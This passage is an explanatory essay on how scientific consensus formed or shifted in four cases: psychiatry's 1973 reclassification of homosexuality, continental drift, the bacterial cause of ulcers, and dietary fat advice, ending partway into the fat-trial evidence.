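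Opponents of Spitzer's definition objected that a lack of distress can be a sign of serious illness, as when a manic patient feels wonderful. The definition still covers most such patients, because they function badly. It was harder to explain why the manual still classed contented fetishists as disordered but not contented homosexuals. Spitzer conceded that mild voyeurism might not meet his definition either. When the association reprinted the manual, it kept the other sexual deviations and acknowledged in a footnote that the manual's general description of them was inconsistent with the new thinking.

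Critics charged that psychiatrists had settled a scientific question by vote. Drescher answers that members voted on whether to support the trustees, not on whether homosexuality was a disorder. This distinction is weak, since a vote against the trustees would have reversed the change. His stronger point is that the people who demanded the referendum wanted to keep the diagnosis. Bieber said he opposed deciding scientific questions democratically, but that the trustees had already done so.

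Pressure from activists explains why psychiatrists took up the question when they did, but it does not show that they answered it wrongly. Much of the research that changed Spitzer's mind was published before the protests began, and the old classification had never been based on better research. When the association compiled its 1952 manual, nobody had shown that homosexual people outside clinics and prisons were ill.

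Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets*, compare the decision with the astronomers' 2006 vote on Pluto. They argue that voting is reasonable when the evidence does not compel one answer and the decision cannot wait. In their view, the losers in both disputes were upset that the wrong group of experts had been given authority, which in psychiatry meant younger, research-minded academics instead of practising psychoanalysts. Socarides later dismissed the referendum, claiming that only 25% of eligible members had voted. Turnout was actually 56%, since the count adds up to 10,031 ballots and Kihss (1974), in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, gives 17,910 eligible voters.

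Psychiatrists had less freedom to wait than astronomers did with Pluto's status, because officials were using the diagnosis against people. Silverstein told the committee about a homosexual man whom the New York Taxi Commission required to have a psychiatric evaluation twice a year to prove he was fit to drive.

### What evidence could settle

Whether homosexual people are regularly distressed or unable to function is a factual question. By 1973 researchers had enough evidence to reject the claim that all of them were severely disturbed, so psychiatrists had been wrong about that. More data would not have decided what makes a condition a disorder, because that is a matter of definition.

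Even if Hooker had tested 30,000 pairs of men with perfect instruments and found no difference in distress or functioning, psychiatrists could have accepted every measurement and still disagreed about whether homosexuality was a disorder. A psychiatrist who shared Spitzer's definition would have concluded that it was not, while one who defined disorder as a failure to develop heterosexually would have concluded that all 30,000 homosexual men were disordered but coping well.

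People can still argue about definitions, as Spitzer did with his list of absurd diagnoses. Anyone who counts less-than-optimal functioning as a disorder has to explain why vegetarianism isn't one. A psychiatrist could answer that heterosexuality matters more than diet, but that is a value judgement. Spitzer came to the same conclusion in 1981, arguing in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* that the dispute was about a value judgement on heterosexuality and not really about the facts.

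Spitzer's wording required the condition itself to cause the distress, so applying his test means first working out where the distress comes from. *Sexual orientation and gender identity*, a 2015 review, links the higher rates of psychological distress among lesbian, gay and bisexual people to discrimination and their minority status. Higher average distress alone doesn't show that homosexuality meets Spitzer's test, because by that reasoning any persecuted group could be diagnosed with a disorder.

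### The diagnoses that remained

The trustees' compromise left a diagnosis that was hard to defend. Ronald Gold, the activist who had brought Spitzer to the gathering in Honolulu, had objected in 1973 that heterosexual people could be unhappy with their orientation too. In DSM-III (1980) the association replaced "sexual orientation disturbance" with "ego-dystonic homosexuality", meaning homosexuality that the person does not want. Critics asked whether short people who disliked their height were also mentally ill. The association dropped the diagnosis in 1987, decades before most Americans supported same-sex marriage. The World Health Organization removed homosexuality itself from its International Classification of Diseases in 1990. It kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their orientation until the next edition, which its member states adopted in 2019.

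Spitzer's 1973 proposal also included four statements that he thought hardly anyone could disagree with. One was that modern methods of treatment enabled a significant proportion of homosexuals who wanted to change their orientation to do so. Drescher writes that nobody had ever properly verified the cures that psychoanalysts reported.

In 2003 Spitzer published a study that seemed to support the claim that gay people could change their orientation. He had interviewed 200 people by telephone, all of whom said they had changed, and most described a lasting shift towards heterosexuality. Many had come to him through religious groups and therapists who promoted such change, so he was relying on a self-selected group, much as Bieber had. He also had no way to tell whether they were deceiving him or themselves. In 2012 Spitzer wrote that his critics had been largely right, and apologised to gay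 people who had wasted time and energy on therapy of this kind because they believed he had shown it worked.

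## Why did most geologists reject continental drift for half a century, then accept it within a decade?

The psychiatrists' dispute was partly about a definition, but the dispute over continental drift was about a physical fact, whether continents move sideways across the Earth. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that they do. Most geologists in the United States and Britain rejected the idea until the 1960s, when nearly all of them accepted it within a few years.

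### Wegener's case

Wegener set out his theory in a 1912 lecture and expanded it into a book in 1915. He argued that today's continents were once a single landmass, Pangaea, which had broken apart. The coasts of Africa and South America look as if they would fit together. Belts of rock that stop at one coast continue on the other, and Wegener compared this to fitting a torn newspaper together and finding that the lines of print run across the tear. Both continents have fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small aquatic reptile, and of the same extinct plants. Ancient glaciers left debris in parts of Africa and India that are now hot, which makes sense if those places were once near the South Pole.

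Geologists already knew about many of these matches and had other explanations. The Austrian Eduard Suess taught that the Earth was cooling and shrinking, so that its crust wrinkled like the skin of a drying apple and parts collapsed to form oceans. He thought land had once connected Africa to South America and had since sunk. The American James Dwight Dana held that the continents and oceans were permanent.

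By the 1920s, the theory that the Earth was shrinking had three problems, according to Oreskes's short history of the dispute, *Continental Drift*. The folds in the Alps and the Appalachians implied hundreds of miles of squeezing, far more than cooling could produce. Physicists had found that radioactive elements heat the Earth from within, so it might not be cooling steadily. Gravity measurements also showed that mountains and continents float on denser rock, a condition called isostasy, so a continent could not sink and become ocean floor. Wegener concluded that if the continents were once connected and the land between them could not have sunk, the continents must have moved apart.

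### The objections of 1926 and 1928

The American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York in November 1926. Historians have often blamed it for turning Americans against Wegener. *American Intransigence* (Newman, 1995) argues that the meeting mattered far less than the book that followed in 1928, *Theory of Continental Drift*, by van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and colleagues. Seven of the book's nine American contributors argued against Wegener. None of its five European contributors, who included Wegener, rejected drift outright.

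*Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (Krill, 2011) reprints the abstracts and many passages from the papers. Several critics attacked the fit of the coasts. Charles Schuchert, a palaeontologist at Yale, calculated that joining Newfoundland to Ireland and Brazil to Africa would leave Central America 1,200 miles from South America. His colleague Chester Longwell showed that Australia fits rather well into the Arabian Sea, although nobody thought it had come from there. Longwell's example was a good reason not to rely on outlines alone. But Wegener's case also depended on rocks and fossils, and the rocks around the Arabian Sea do not match Australia's.

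Schuchert also examined the fossils. He estimated that 50 to 75% of the marine species on the two sides of the Atlantic should be identical if the continents had been joined, and found only about 5%. He admitted that some similarities between Africa and South America were striking, but he gave more weight to the African reptiles that nobody had found in South America. The lack of South American finds was weak evidence, because the fossils might not have been discovered yet.

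Wegener's critics also objected that he had no force strong enough to move continents. He had suggested a slight push towards the equator from the Earth's rotation, and the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon. The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued in his textbook *The Earth* (1924) that these forces were far too weak to drive continents through solid ocean floor. William Bowie, of the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, asked how the ocean floor could keep its steep relief if its rock had no strength. Jeffreys and Bowie were right on this point, since continents do not plough through the ocean floor and neither of Wegener's forces moves them.

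Other contributors disliked the way Wegener reasoned. Rollin Chamberlin, of the University of Chicago, repeated a remark that believing Wegener would require geologists to "forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years". Longwell wrote that geologists were testing the hypothesis with "exceptional severity" because accepting it would mean discarding long-held theories.

It was reasonable to hold drift to a demanding standard, since it would overturn much of geology, but American geologists did not hold a rival explanation to the same standard. In 1932 Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow land bridges, like the isthmus of Panama, had once linked the continents and later sunk. Oreskes points out that the only evidence for most of these bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain. American geologists widely accepted them anyway, and Newman regards the 1932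 articles as the final blow to drift in the United States.

Schuchert also misrepresented other people's work, whether carelessly or deliberately. Krill found that Schuchert quoted the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly's complaint that Wegener had no force to move the continents, but stopped just before Daly said he had found one. Krill calls his own book revisionist and plainly sides with Wegener, but he prints Daly's passage so that readers can compare it with the quotation.

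### Where drift had supporters

Geologists' opinions of drift depended a good deal on where they worked. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit compared the rocks of South America and southern Africa in a 1927 book, and ten years later he published *Our Wandering Continents*, a long synthesis of the evidence for drift. He knew the rocks on both sides of the Atlantic firsthand, while Schuchert tested the comparison using maps and published reports.

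In continental Europe, geologists who studied the Alps had already concluded that large sheets of rock had slid long distances sideways. Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, the Dutch geologist who edited the 1928 volume, thought this was why Europeans found drift easier to believe. Drift had supporters in the United States too, including Daly and Frank Taylor, who had his own theory of sliding continents, so the publisher's summary of Oreskes's *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) slightly overstates the case when it describes American earth scientists as "united in their opposition".

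### Was the missing force the main reason?

According to Oreskes, geologists had several candidates for a force that could move the continents. She therefore calls it false to say, as textbooks often have, that they rejected drift because nobody could find one. Daly suggested that continents slid downhill under gravity. John Joly, in Dublin, thought that heat from radioactivity periodically melted the rock beneath them, so that even small forces could shift them.

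The British geologist Arthur Holmes came closest to the modern answer. In 1927 he proposed that radioactive heat makes the Earth's mantle, the thick layer of rock below the crust, circulate very slowly. Hot rock rises, spreads sideways and carries the continents with it, then cools and sinks. Critics objected that earthquake waves travel through the mantle as if it were rigid. Holmes replied that a material can be rigid during a sudden shock and still flow under steady pressure over millions of years.

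Oreskes argues that American hostility to drift had other causes. American geologists believed that a good scientist should weigh several hypotheses against the observations, and they thought Wegener had chosen his theory first and then looked for support. Many also held that geology was scientific only if it used present conditions to interpret the past. They inferred ancient climates from fossils this way, and drift made those inferences unreliable because moving continents and oceans would change climates and the animals that lived in them.

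The third cause was a commitment to one explanation of how mountains float. Their rock may be lighter than the rock around them, or they may have deep roots, as a tall iceberg does. Bowie and John Hayford had assumed the first, with every column of crust reaching down to the same depth, and had predicted gravity across the United States very precisely. Colliding continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which contradicted their assumption, so American geologists kept the assumption and rejected drift.

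Oreskes's account explains why Americans were harsher than Europeans, but it can't fully explain the rejection, because Jeffreys was British and rejected drift on physical grounds. Holmes made his proposal after the New York meeting, and 35 years later the American geologist Harry Hess still described mantle convection as a radical hypothesis that few geologists accepted. So the critics had possible forces to consider, but none had been confirmed. But geologists accepted moving continents in the late 1960s while they were still arguing about what drove them. The lack of an agreed force was therefore a reason for doubt, but strong enough evidence of movement could outweigh it.

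### The evidence that changed minds

The first new evidence was magnetic. When lava cools, minerals in it preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, and averaged over a few thousand years its angle below or above the horizontal depends on latitude:

tan(angle) = 2 × tan(latitude).

A rock whose magnetism is tilted at 49° formed about 30° from the equator, wherever it lies today, provided that the rock itself has not been tilted since. In the 1950s two British groups, led by Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn, used such rocks to work out where the magnetic pole had been at different times. The pole seemed to have wandered, which could mean that either the pole or the continents had moved. But rocks from Europe, North America, India and Australia gave different paths for the pole, and the Earth has only one north magnetic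 pole at a time. The paths can be reconciled if the continents have moved relative to one another.

Hess (1962), in *History of Ocean Basins*, suggested how continents might have moved. Surveys had found long ridges running through the oceans, with unusually hot rock and shallow earthquakes along their crests. The sediment on the ocean floor was surprisingly thin, which suggested that the floor was much younger than the continents. Hess proposed that mantle rock rises at the ridges, forms new ocean floor, spreads to both sides and eventually sinks at deep trenches. Continents would ride passively on the moving mantle rather than plough through the ocean floor. He had so little direct evidence that he called the paper "an essay in geopoetry".

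Sea-floor spreading soon became testable because the Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses. Vine and Matthews (1963), in *Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges*, reasoned that new floor would take on the direction of the field as it cooled, then move away from the ridge. After many reversals, the floor should consist of strips parallel to the ridge, magnetised in alternate directions. They had studied a small area of the Carlsberg Ridge in the Indian Ocean, where one of two volcano-like hills appeared to be magnetised in the opposite direction to today's field. Their model fitted the measurements better than a model of uniformly magnetised rock, but they acknowledged that strips of strongly and weakly magnetised rock could produce a similar pattern without any reversals.

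Many scientists were unconvinced. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected it as too speculative, according to the Geological Survey of Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)*. Vine (1966) listed several objections, including one geophysicist's claim that the ridges had no stripes parallel to the central one.

The ship Eltanin collected much better data in 1965, when it crossed the ridge between New Zealand and Chile. On the leg known as Eltanin-19, the magnetic readings on one side of the ridge were almost a mirror image of those on the other. Malinverno notes that the symmetry was clear for nearly 500 km from the crest, compared with about 100 km in earlier work.

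Pitman and Heirtzler (1966), in *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge*, compared the stripes with the known dates of magnetic reversals over the previous 3.4 million years. The widths matched if the floor had moved away from the ridge at a steady 4.5 cm a year on each side. They then used the more distant stripes to estimate the dates of reversals back to 10 million years ago. When they compressed the Pacific pattern to allow for a rate of 1 cm a year at a ridge near Iceland, it matched the readings there fairly well. Unrelated variations in rock would be unlikely to produce the same sequence in two oceans.

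Geologists now date the last full reversal of the Earth's magnetic field to 0.78 million years ago. If a ship finds the boundary left by that reversal in the sea floor 20 km from the crest of a ridge, the floor has moved 2,000,000 cm in 780,000 years, or about 2.6 cm a year. If the other side has moved at the same speed, the ocean is widening by about 5.1 cm a year. Pitman and Heirtzler dated this reversal to 0.70 million years ago, which would give 2.9 cm a year on each side. An error in the date changes the calculated rate, but it can't create the matching magnetic patterns on the two sides of the ridge.

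The direction of slip in earthquakes provided a separate test. Long cracks called fracture zones cut across the ocean ridges, and the ridge crest on one side of a crack is often far from the crest on the other. Where a crack runs east to west, for example, the northern piece of ridge might lie west of the southern piece. If the crack had broken a single straight ridge and pulled the pieces apart, the northern side should still be slipping west. But if both pieces are producing new floor, the floor between them moves east from the northern piece and west from the southern one, so the northern side of that stretch slips east. The Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson had predicted this in 1965.

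Sykes (1967), in *Mechanism of Earthquakes and Nature of Faulting on the Mid-Oceanic Ridges*, used a new worldwide network of seismographs to work out how the rock had moved in 17 earthquakes. Ten were on fracture zones, and in all ten the rock had slipped in the direction Wilson predicted. If both directions had been equally likely, the chance of all ten matching his prediction would have been 1 in 1,024. Most of the earthquakes on fracture zones also lay between the two pieces of ridge, where spreading makes the two sides slide past each other.

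In 1967 and 1968, Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker in California, and Jason Morgan at Princeton, independently showed that the Earth's surface moves as a set of rigid plates. By the early 1970s, plate tectonics was the central theory of the earth sciences.

Satellites have since measured the movement directly. Iceland lies on the ridge system that Pitman and Heirtzler used for their check, and satellite positioning shows it widening by about 2 cm a year. That agrees with their figure of 1 cm on each side, even though the magnetic stripes record an average over millions of years and the satellite data cover only a few decades.

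### Was it unreasonable to reject drift in 1926?

Geologists in 1926 had good reasons not to accept Wegener's theory as he stated it. The forces he proposed were too weak, and he thought Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, far faster than it really is. Almost nobody had studied the deep ocean floor, where the most persuasive evidence turned out to be. Much of that evidence came from surveys that the US Navy funded for military purposes after the Second World War, so geologists in the 1920s could not have found it by reasoning more carefully.

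Dismissing every form of drift was much harder to justify. Wegener had identified a real problem, since fossils and rocks suggested that the continents were once connected, and isostasy meant that a whole continent could not have sunk. Van der Gracht noted in 1928 that most of Wegener's critics in the volume did not oppose large continental movements in principle. Schuchert himself conceded that continents seemed to have moved horizontally by some unknown amount. The reasonable response was to keep investigating, but few people in the United States did.

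Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about how, and the critics who rejected drift were right about several of the details. The story is often simplified to an outsider who was right while the experts were wrong. Geologists became convinced after teams measuring different things, on land and at sea, got results that sea-floor spreading had predicted and that could easily have come out otherwise. It is harder to say whether that pattern can identify a lasting consensus in advance. The new consensus was not unanimous, since Jeffreys still rejected plate tectonics when he died in 1989, by which time astronomers had used radio telescopes to measure the Atlantic getting wider.

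## Was the discovery that bacteria cause ulcers really resisted by a closed profession?

Geologists in 1926 did not yet have most of the evidence that later persuaded them. Popular accounts of stomach ulcers describe much worse behavior by doctors, who refused to consider evidence they already had. In these accounts, two Australians, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, discovered that a bacterium causes ulcers, and specialists mocked them until Marshall drank the bacteria to prove it. Weintraub (2010) writes in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* that the medical elite were wrong "and didn't want to hear otherwise".

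Some specialists did call the idea absurd. But most researchers came round within about ten years, and Marshall never gave himself an ulcer.

### Acid, stress and the missing bacteria

A peptic ulcer is a sore in the lining of the stomach (a gastric ulcer) or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine (a duodenal ulcer). In 1910 Karl Schwarz coined the slogan "no acid, no ulcer", and the American surgeon Lester Dragstedt later showed that strong stomach acid could cause ulcers by itself. In 1943 Dragstedt introduced an operation to cut the nerve controlling acid secretion. It remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s, when drugs such as cimetidine (Tagamet) began to relieve ulcers without surgery.

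Many doctors also blamed the mind. In 1934 the psychoanalyst Franz Alexander proposed that ulcers came from suppressed desires, such as the desire to be fed. Others tried to define an "ulcer personality". The number of soldiers with ulcers rose sharply during the Second World War, which seemed to support the link with stress. But on the Eastern Front, ulcers were less common among front-line soldiers than among those further back. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) shows that by about 1950 many doctors believed several causes worked together. According to *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997), by the early 1980s most specialists put acid first and treated stress as one possible cause of excess acid.

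Researchers had seen bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century, and some had tried to prove that bacteria caused ulcers, but they blamed the wrong ones. One blamed a common gut bacterium, and nobody could reproduce his results. Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci that spread through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils, and he advised surgeons to remove the source. Others could not replicate his experiments, and people with infected teeth often had healthy stomachs. In 1940 Freedberg and Barron found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, but their study was small and inconclusive. Most doctors assumed that acid kept a healthy stomach sterile, so they attributed any bacteria to contamination or to the ulcer itself.

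In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer seemed to confirm this. He examined stomach samples from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria. But he had used a stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly. Freedberg and Barron had warned about the problem, and Palmer cited their paper.

Historians and philosophers have often blamed Palmer for ending research on bacteria and ulcers. To check this, Radomski and his co-authors searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. The search missed work in other languages, and software rather than people had indexed some of the papers. Still, the large gap suggests that researchers had largely given up on bacteria before Palmer published anything.

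### What Warren and Marshall found

In 1979 Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, noticed spiral bacteria in a sample from an inflamed stomach, and he used a silver stain to see them more clearly. He had a steady supply of samples because flexible endoscopes, which doctors pass down the throat to look inside the stomach, had become standard equipment in the 1970s. Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981.

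About thirty attempts to grow the bacteria failed, partly because the laboratory threw the dishes away after two days. Over the Easter weekend of 1982 the staff left a dish in the incubator for five days, and colonies appeared. Biologists now call the species *Helicobacter pylori*.

Between April and June of that year, Marshall also collected samples from 100 patients due for an endoscopy. Separate departments recorded the symptoms, the endoscopy findings and the bacteria, and nobody saw a patient's complete results until the statistician had all the data. Warren and Marshall reported in 1984 that 58 of the patients had the bacteria, including all 13 with duodenal ulcers. If ulcer patients had been no more likely than the others to carry the bacteria, the chance of all 13 having them would have been less than 1 in 1,000.

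The association was therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the bacteria might have settled in stomachs that were already diseased. Warren and Marshall said in their paper that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect.

Microbiologists had a traditional way to prove that a microbe causes a disease, known as Koch's postulates. The researcher finds the microbe consistently in diseased tissue, grows it in the laboratory, and uses it to produce the disease in a new host. Marshall tried to infect pigs and failed. In July 1984, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling*, he had a technician scrape two dishes of bacteria into some beef broth, and he drank it.

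An earlier examination had shown that Marshall's stomach was healthy. After a week he was vomiting and had foul breath, and a biopsy then found the bacteria and gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Thagard writes in one place that the gastritis cleared up on its own, and in another that Marshall took an antibiotic on the fourteenth day. He did not develop an ulcer in either version, so Kao (2000), in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD*, is wrong that Marshall documented "the formation of his stomach ulcers" and their cure.

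The experiment showed, in one person, that *H. pylori* could inflame a healthy stomach. It could not have settled whether the bacterium causes ulcers, whatever the outcome, because most infected people never get an ulcer.

### The trials that carried the argument

If the bacteria caused ulcers, killing them should stop ulcers from coming back. Acid-reducing drugs healed most ulcers, but specialists knew the ulcers often returned when patients stopped taking the drugs.

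Between April 1985 and August 1987, Marshall, Warren and seven colleagues enrolled 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly assigned each patient to eight weeks of cimetidine or bismuth, a metal compound that kills the bacteria in the laboratory, and also gave each patient either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. Without bismuth, tinidazole did little because the bacteria quickly became resistant, but the two together cleared the infection in 20 of 27 patients. Over the next 12 months, ulcers came back in 84% of the patients who were still infected and in 21% of those who were not.

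These percentages, published in 1988, compare patients whose infection had gone with patients whose infection had persisted, rather than the team's randomly assigned groups. Most of the patients whose infection had gone had taken bismuth. Critics argued that bismuth might heal ulcers by protecting the stomach lining, whatever it did to the bacteria. Bismuth also turns stools black, so patients could guess which treatment they were getting.

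In 1993, Hentschel and colleagues in Austria answered the objection by leaving out bismuth. All their patients took ranitidine, an acid-reducing drug, and half also took two antibiotics, amoxicillin and metronidazole. Ulcers returned in about 85% of the patients on ranitidine alone and fewer than 10% of those who had also taken antibiotics. Neither bismuth nor ranitidine could explain the difference.

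In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health held a conference on the question. A panel of 14 people who had not publicly taken a side heard 22 speakers, some of whom still doubted that the bacteria caused ulcers. The panel concluded that doctors should give antimicrobial drugs to ulcer patients who had the infection. Warren and Marshall received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

### How closed was the profession?

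Warren and Marshall did meet resistance. The Australian Gastroenterological Society accepted 59 of the 67 papers submitted for its 1983 meeting but rejected Marshall's. *The Lancet* received negative reviews of the 100-patient study. Martin Blaser, an American specialist in infectious diseases, heard Marshall speak in 1983 and thought he was "a madman".

But *The Lancet* had already published the pair's first letters about the bacteria in 1983, and it printed the full study in 1984 despite the reviews. Microbiologists from several countries took an interest when Marshall presented his results at a workshop in Brussels in 1983. Thagard's *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997) describes how these researchers, who had no acid theory to defend, soon found the same bacteria in their own patients, and gastroenterologists then began to take the work seriously. By 1989 other scientists had published well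 over 100 papers on the subject. Blaser himself became one of the leading researchers in the field. The epidemiologist David Forman set out to refute what he called a "totally crazy hypothesis", but concluded that the infection contributed to both ulcers and stomach cancer.

The sceptics also had a reasonable case at first. In the mid-1980s, as Thagard notes, there was little evidence that the bacteria caused ulcers, and even gastroenterologists who found the idea interesting were annoyed that Marshall pushed it so hard. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and that Marshall called his opponents the "Acid Mafia". It was reasonable for the sceptics to ask for a trial before changing how they treated patients, but they should not have called Marshall mad for suggesting one.

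Just under ten years passed between the 1984 paper and the panel's statement. Much of that time was unavoidable, because researchers had to recruit patients and then wait a year to see whose ulcers returned. A lack of money probably caused some of the remaining delay. The antibiotics were cheap generic drugs, so no company would profit from proving they worked, and many researchers paid for early experiments with funds meant for other projects. Thagard found no sign that the makers of Tagamet and Zantac (ranitidine) fought the new theory, although it threatened two of the most profitable drugs ever sold. Pfizer helped fund Marshall's trial.

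John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, is a better example of someone who faced a closed profession. He began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. He does not seem to have run a controlled trial, so other doctors had no good way of knowing whether he was right. But nobody with more resources ran one either, and ulcer patients continued to have surgery for another two decades.

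### Can scientists agree too soon?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer case in 2010 to argue that a group of scientists can abandon the right idea even if none of them is biased or careless. In his view, the danger comes from sharing results too widely. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model using doctors who must choose between two drugs.

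In the simplest version, the doctors know that the old drug works 50% of the time. The new drug works 50.1% of the time, but all they know is that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better. She then updates her confidence in the new drug using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. If the new drug works for k patients out of 1,000, Bayes's rule tells her to multiply the odds that it is the better drug by

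(0.501/0.499)^(2k − 1000).

Suppose a doctor is 52% confident in the new drug, and then learns that it worked for only 480 patients in a batch of 1,000. The exponent is −40, so her confidence drops to 48% and she goes back to the old drug. The new drug does this badly, or worse, in about one batch in ten. If all the doctors see the same unlucky batch, everyone who only slightly preferred the new drug may drop it at once. They already know how well the old drug works, so they learn nothing by using it, and once nobody is testing the new drug, the group can never discover its mistake.

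If the doctors instead form a ring, and each hears only from two neighbours, an unlucky batch reaches fewer people and someone is more likely to keep testing. Zollman found that groups whose members all shared results with each other agreed faster but were wrong more often. Stubborn researchers protected a group much as limited contact did. But when he combined stubbornness with limited contact, the groups failed to agree at all, so he concluded that disagreement is useful only for a while.

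Rosenstock and her co-authors reran the simulations with different numbers. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell to less than 2 percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained less from limiting contact. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, groups in full contact were right 99.1% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the rings were always right but took 1,977 rounds. Limiting contact helped only when there were few researchers, their samples were small and the two options were nearly equal. Researchers in those conditions are already short of data, so Rosenstock and her co-authors suggest that they would do better to demand more evidence before dropping an idea than to restrict who sees the results.

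Ulcers are a poor example of Zollman's mechanism. Researchers had lost interest in bacteria before Palmer's study, and they were weighing many possible causes, not two. Antibiotics also cut the recurrence rate from about 85% to under 10%, a difference large enough for a trial to detect with a few dozen patients. Palmer's mistake came from a stain that failed to show the bacteria, whereas the model describes unlucky samples, which larger ones can correct. The stain would have been just as misleading in 10,000 biopsies as in 1,180.

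Radomski and colleagues add that when scientists share an erroneous study widely, more people can spot the error. They doubt that history offers a better example of the danger Zollman described, though they accept that his model shows how it could arise. The early history of ulcer research suggests a simpler problem, which is that researchers had tested the wrong bacteria, and after those failures hardly anyone looked for the right one.

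### What remains of the old view

Doctors now regard *H. pylori* and anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as aspirin and ibuprofen, as the two main causes of peptic ulcers. These painkillers reduce the body's production of substances that protect the stomach lining. In 1997, Thagard attributed about 35% of gastric ulcers to them. Antibiotics don't help an ulcer caused only by painkillers, so doctors test patients for the infection and ask what medicines they take.

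Infection alone does not explain who gets ill. The review *Managing dangerous liaisons* reports that about half of the world's population carries *H. pylori*. Most carriers never develop an ulcer, and between 1 and 3% of carriers develop stomach cancer. In 1994 the World Health Organization's cancer agency made *H. pylori* the first bacterium on its list of known human carcinogens.

The specialists of 1980 were wrong that the stomach is sterile and that excess acid is the main cause of ulcers, but they were right that acid matters. The usual first treatment for the infection is now two weeks of bismuth, two antibiotics and a drug that suppresses acid. In a Dutch trial from 1995, bismuth and two antibiotics cured 83% of patients, and adding an acid suppressor raised the figure to 98%.

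## Was the advice to eat less fat overturned, or only revised?

Most ulcer specialists waited for trials before changing how they treated patients. Health authorities, by contrast, advised people to eat less fat nearly thirty years before the largest trial of that advice reported its results. The trial found no benefit for the heart, and many people have concluded that the experts were simply wrong about fat. Others reply that the experts were right about saturated fat and that the public heard a garbled version of their advice.

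Both sides can point to evidence because the advice combined four claims. The first was that eating a lot of fat of any kind causes heart disease. The second was that saturated fat, which is plentiful in butter, cheese and fatty meat, causes it, and the third was that the cholesterol in foods such as eggs does. The fourth, seldom stated openly, was that replacing fat with carbohydrate would help, even refined carbohydrate such as white bread.

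### From Keys to the Dietary Goals

The American physiologist Ancel Keys did more than anyone to link diet with heart disease. In 1953 he published a graph of fat consumption and deaths from heart disease in six countries. Four years later, Jacob Yerushalmy and Herman Hilleboe showed that the correlation was weaker across all 22 countries with data. The Seven Countries Study began in 1958 and followed nearly 13,000 middle-aged men. Critics often accuse Keys of picking seven countries that fitted his theory and ignoring the rest, but they are confusing this study with the 1953 graph.

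The study linked heart disease closely to saturated fat and much less closely to total fat. Men in Crete got about 40% of their energy from fat, mostly olive oil, and had very little heart disease. Men in eastern Finland ate about as much fat, much of it from dairy foods, and had the most heart disease. Keys's own results were therefore a reason to doubt that all fat was harmful, but they could not prove that saturated fat was to blame, since Crete and Finland differ in many other ways.

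Keys and his colleagues also ran feeding experiments, which they summed up in an equation. Leaving out a term for cholesterol in food, one version is

change in blood cholesterol (mg/dL) = 1.35 × (2 × change in saturated fat − change in polyunsaturated fat),

with both fats measured as a percentage of energy. Polyunsaturated fat is the main kind in corn and soybean oil. If a man replaces 5% of his energy from saturated fat with starch, his cholesterol should fall by about 14 mg/dL. If he replaces it with polyunsaturated fat, the fall should be about 20. Replacing olive oil with starch should make almost no difference, because olive oil is mostly monounsaturated fat, which does not appear in the equation.

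In 1961 the American Heart Association advised heart attack survivors to eat less saturated fat and somewhat more polyunsaturated fat. According to *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, no randomised trial had yet tested whether this would protect them, and some scientists were warning against mistaking correlation for causation.

A US Senate committee chaired by George McGovern extended the advice to everyone in its 1977 *Dietary Goals*. The committee told Americans to cut fat from about 40% of their calories to 30%, and to eat more starch and less sugar. Nutrition researcher Robert Olson had pleaded with the committee to wait for more research. McGovern answered that senators, unlike scientists, could not wait for every last shred of evidence.

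The government published its first *Dietary Guidelines for Americans* in 1980. That year, the Food and Nutrition Board of the National Academy of Sciences found no good reason for healthy people to cut fat or cholesterol. Opponents could easily dismiss the board because some of its members had consulted for food companies, but the board was right that nobody had done the trials.

In 1984, a conference panel at the National Institutes of Health considered a large trial of the drug cholestyramine, which had reduced heart attacks and coronary deaths by 19% in a study of 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. The panel then recommended a lower-fat diet for everyone over the age of two, extending the result from a drug to a diet and from high-risk men to women and children.

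### What the trials found

The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, tested a low-fat diet by randomly assigning 48,835 women past menopause either to eat as usual or to attend group sessions on cutting fat to 20% of their calories and eating more fruit, vegetables and grains. The women in the sessions missed the target, but their fat intake fell 8.2 percentage points below the comparison group's. *Dietary Fats and Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases* reports that the two groups did not differ in their rates of heart disease or stroke after an average of 8.1 years.

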